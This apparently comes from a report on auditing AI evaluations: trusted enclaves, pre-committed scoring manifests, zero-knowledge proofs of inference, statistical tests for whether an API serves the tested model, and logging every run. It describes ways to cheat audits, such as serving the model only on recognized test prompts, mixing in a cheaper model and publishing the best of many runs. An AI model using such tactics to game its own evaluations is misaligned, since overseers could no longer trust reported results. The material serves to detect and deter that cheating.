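3. The developer and the auditor each check the signature and compare the hash with that of the approved software. The developer then encrypts the model so that only this enclave can read it, and the auditor does the same with the code and questions.
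4. The enclave decrypts the files, hashes them and runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area that keeps either side's files from interfering with the record.
5. The chip signs a record that ties the hashes to the result. The record goes into a transparency log, a public list from which nobody can remove an entry unnoticed.

Customers can later use the model in another enclave, which stops if the model's hash differs from that of the audited model. Each reply comes with a signed record linking it to the prompt, the model and the audit result.

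The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. To save memory, the researchers quantized the model, storing each parameter less precisely, in 4 bits. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU, model in 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
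| Accuracy on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor and 48 times as much as a GPU, the kind of chip that normally runs these models. (The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, but that is the ordinary processor's cost relative to a GPU.) The extra cost hardly matters for a single test. Generating 500 answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $29 in the enclave instead of 60 cents on a GPU, but it would take about 75 hours instead of 41 minutes.

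Model size is a bigger obstacle. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs with built-in protection to reduce the overhead to about five times, but the largest models need several GPUs, and the protection they describe didn't extend across more than one. Their design therefore lets an enclave quantize a model and sign a record linking the two versions. This record proves which model the quantized version came from, but not that the two behave alike. In the prototype, the quantized model scored 7.5 points lower on MMLU, although the two set-ups also differed in how much text the model could take in.

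Everyone also has to trust the hardware maker, here Amazon. Researchers have broken some protected chips, for example by interfering with how they address memory. Repeating the audit on chips from several makers would make a false result harder to produce, but it would also increase the risk of a leak, because breaking any one of the chips could expose both the model and the questions.

The enclave releases only one aggregated result. This helps keep the questions secret and makes it hard for the auditor's code to leak the weights. It also prevents outsiders from comparing two models question by question, so the auditor has to write the code for any error bars before the test is run.

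### Fixing the rules in advance

A signed record shows which scoring rule someone used, but they might have chosen the rule after seeing the answers. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) addresses a version of this problem in research funding, where an agency wants a language model to help score proposals. The agency keeps the scoring criteria secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to them, but a rejected applicant may suspect that the agency changed the criteria partway through.

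In Bicakci's design, the agency publishes a reference manifest when it adopts its policy, with hashes of the approved model, criteria, prompt and software. The agency signs the manifest and enters it in a transparency log, which fixes the date. Whenever an enclave starts, the chip measures what the enclave has loaded, and an outside verifier compares the measurement with the manifest. If the agency adds a line to the criteria after reading the proposals, the hashes no longer match. The agency can publish a new manifest, but everyone will see when it did so.

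A developer that has promised extra safeguards if a model completes more than 25% of a set of dangerous tasks could do the same with its definition of "completes". If the result were 27%, the developer couldn't quietly stop counting tasks the model had solved with a hint.

Bicakci recommends that an independent body keep the manifest, because an agency that keeps its own has a conflict of interest. The paper describes a design and doesn't measure its cost, but parts of the design already exist. Microsoft runs a language model service on protected hardware and publishes a policy listing the approved versions. Anthropic describes its research on such systems as early work.

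Bicakci notes that attestation can't show that the model judged a proposal well. The same applies to benchmarks. A perfectly attested run of SWE-bench Verified would still mark correct fixes as wrong on the tasks with faulty tests, and a signed DualChem score would be no better evidence of what a novice could do with the model's help than an unsigned one.

### Proving the result without showing the model

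A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies this to test results. The developer publishes the model's outputs, a hash of its weights, and a proof that a model with that hash produces those outputs from the test inputs. A further proof can hide the individual outputs and reveal only the accuracy. The verifier needs neither the weights nor a trusted chip, though the proof reveals the general type of model.

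It may seem odd that anyone could check a huge calculation without repeating it. Much of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. To check whether C is really the product of tables A and B, a verifier can pick a random column of numbers r and test whether

A(Br) = Cr

For tables with 1,000 rows and columns, this check takes about 3 million multiplications instead of a billion. A wrong C will almost certainly fail if the numbers in r come from a large enough range and the developer committed to C before seeing them. Modern proof systems use similar but more elaborate random checks, along with commitments that keep the numbers hidden.

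One drawback compared with an enclave is that the developer has to see the questions, because it does the calculation. The auditor can make the developer commit to the weights before it sees the questions, but the developer could still train its next model on those questions.

#### What a proof costs

South and colleagues' system was too slow for large models. It needed 46 minutes to prove one inference by nanoGPT, a tiny language model with 250,000 parameters. Each token needs its own proof, so a 500-question test with one-token answers would have taken one machine 16 days. Checking a proof took less than three seconds.

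Proving time depends more on the number of operations than on the number of parameters. An image model with four times as many parameters as nanoGPT took 142 seconds. South and colleagues describe the growth as roughly linear in the number of constraints, the equations that describe the calculation. Their measured times rise faster than that at the high end, where nanoGPT had 4.7 times as many constraints as the image model and took 20 times as long. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports steadier growth for three sizes of GPT-2 with 16 tokens of text. The proofs took 104, 222 and 526 seconds, and the largest model has about six times as many parameters as the smallest.

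Systems built specifically for large language models are much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives 388 seconds for one of them, zkLLM, also from 2024, on a model with 7 billion parameters. Then, in November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and prove that its responses came from that model. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, compares it with a second new system:

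| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model, by parameters | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion (about 16 billion used per token) | Qwen2.5-32B, about 32 billion |
| Speed on one GPU | About 111 tokens per second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |
| Size of a proof | About 18.8 MB | 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary system needs to read the same text. Sable's overhead is 41 to 50 times, which costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. Proving 500 such requests would cost $32 and take about 13 hours. But each Sable proof leaks a little information about the model's weights, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal them all, so for now Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

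#### The model behind the proof

Both systems produce proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Commercial models normally use floating-point numbers, which computers round at each step, so the result can depend on the order in which a chip adds them. Solberg's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. Test scores can differ less than that suggests. On MMLU, the whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.6 points of the originals. The proof still covers only the whole-number version's score, so a developer that sells the original has to show separately how close the two are.

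Song's alternative leaves the commercial system as it is. The provider commits to a record of the whole computation, and a random draw decides which parts it must prove. This guarantee is weaker, because at the default settings a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong and still pass. A cheating provider could also try repeatedly if it were able to discard failed attempts. With a 1-in-1,000 chance of escaping detection each time, it would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts, so Song's design keeps the total risk tiny even over 2⁶⁴ attempts. One proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds, so the method is still far from practical for leading models.

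### Is the served model the one that was tested?

A provider could have one model tested and sell access to another. With South and colleagues' method, a customer can send the provider an earlier reply and ask for proof that the tested model produced it. The provider answers customers at once and generates proofs, which is slow, only when challenged. If the provider used a cheaper model for 10% of replies, challenging 30 replies at random would reveal the substitution about 96% of the time.

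Few providers offer such proofs, so outsiders usually have only the text to go on. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample problem. They collect replies from a trusted copy of the model and from the commercial service, and ask whether both sets could come from the same source. Their measure is

distance = (similarity within the trusted set) + (similarity within the service's set) − 2 × (similarity between the sets)

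where similarity is the average number of positions at which two replies to the same prompt match. Suppose two trusted replies match at 12 positions on average, two of the service's replies at 14, and one of each at 10. The distance is 12 + 14 − 20, or 6. If both sets came from the same model, it would be close to zero. To judge whether 6 is too large to be chance, the tester can shuffle the replies between the sets many times and count how often the distance comes out at least as large.

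In simulations with 25 prompts and ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as quantization, so it would miss a typical change nearly a quarter of the time. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit versions, but this matters little because providers commonly use 16 bits. It nearly always detected when one model was replaced with another, except within the Llama family, where power fell to about 75%.

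Gao and colleagues then checked 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They flagged 11, at a cost of less than $1 per audit. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, chance would account for less than one. Perplexity's version of the smallest model was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this and says the company didn't see the results before publication.)

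A flag doesn't prove fraud, since a watermark or a wrongly set parameter could also cause one. It also doesn't show that the benchmark score is worse, because distance was only moderately related to differences in coding accuracy.

The test also needs a trusted copy of the model, which outsiders don't have for closed models. An auditor could instead save replies from the audited model and later compare them with replies from the public service.

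#### Mixing in a cheaper model

Providers can make detection much harder by substituting only some of the replies. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) analyzes this tactic along with another, in which the provider recognizes test prompts and uses the right model only for those. If a share ρ of replies comes from a substitute, chosen at random, Gao and colleagues' distance shrinks to

ρ² × (distance for a complete substitution)

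At 10%, only a hundredth of the distance remains, and the tester needs roughly 100 times as many replies to detect it.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test that is harder to spot because it uses natural questions and sends each prompt only once. According to *DiFR* (2025), the auditor typically generates 100 replies with a local copy of the model and uses that copy's probabilities to rank the service's reply among them. If the service runs the same model, every rank should be equally likely.

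Honest services also differ from one another because providers choose their own default instructions and randomness settings, so a strict test of equality would flag many of them. *API-TAIL* (2026) is an attempt to detect partial substitution while allowing for these differences. Its evaluation covers 26 honest services and 143,955 responses. One audit of 200 requests costs less than 16 cents in fees.

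After an audit, a company can change how a model behaves without changing its weights, for example by editing the hidden instructions or giving it less time to reason. The weight hash will still match that of the model the auditor tested. Song's commitment therefore covers the hidden instructions and the rule for choosing words as well as the weights.

### Counting the runs

A valid signature doesn't rule out that a developer ran a test many times and published only the best result. Schnabl and colleagues ran the same quantized model on MMLU in three processor set-ups and got 48.6%, 51.4% and 52.6%, a spread they attribute to random word choice. If all three runs had been attested, a developer could have deleted the first two records and published the 52.6% one with a valid signature.

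By itself, a transparency log shows that nobody has removed an entry, but not that the developer entered every run. In Bicakci's design, the signed record leaves the enclave before it reaches the log, so whoever operates the computer could discard it on the way. It would be safer to number each run before it starts, so that a number without a result would reveal a missing run.

An auditor with secret questions can enforce this by sending them only to enclaves whose runs are already in the log. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the auditor has to encrypt the questions separately for each enclave, so the auditor can count how many runs to expect. But their published protocols leave out replay prevention, so a working system would also have to stop the operator from resetting an enclave to an earlier state and running the test again.

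None of this works for a public test such as MMLU, because a developer can try 20 variants, unlogged, on its own computers and run only the best one in the enclave. The attested run will usually erase a lead that came from random word choice, but if the variant happened to suit those particular questions, the signed score will be as inflated as an unsigned one.
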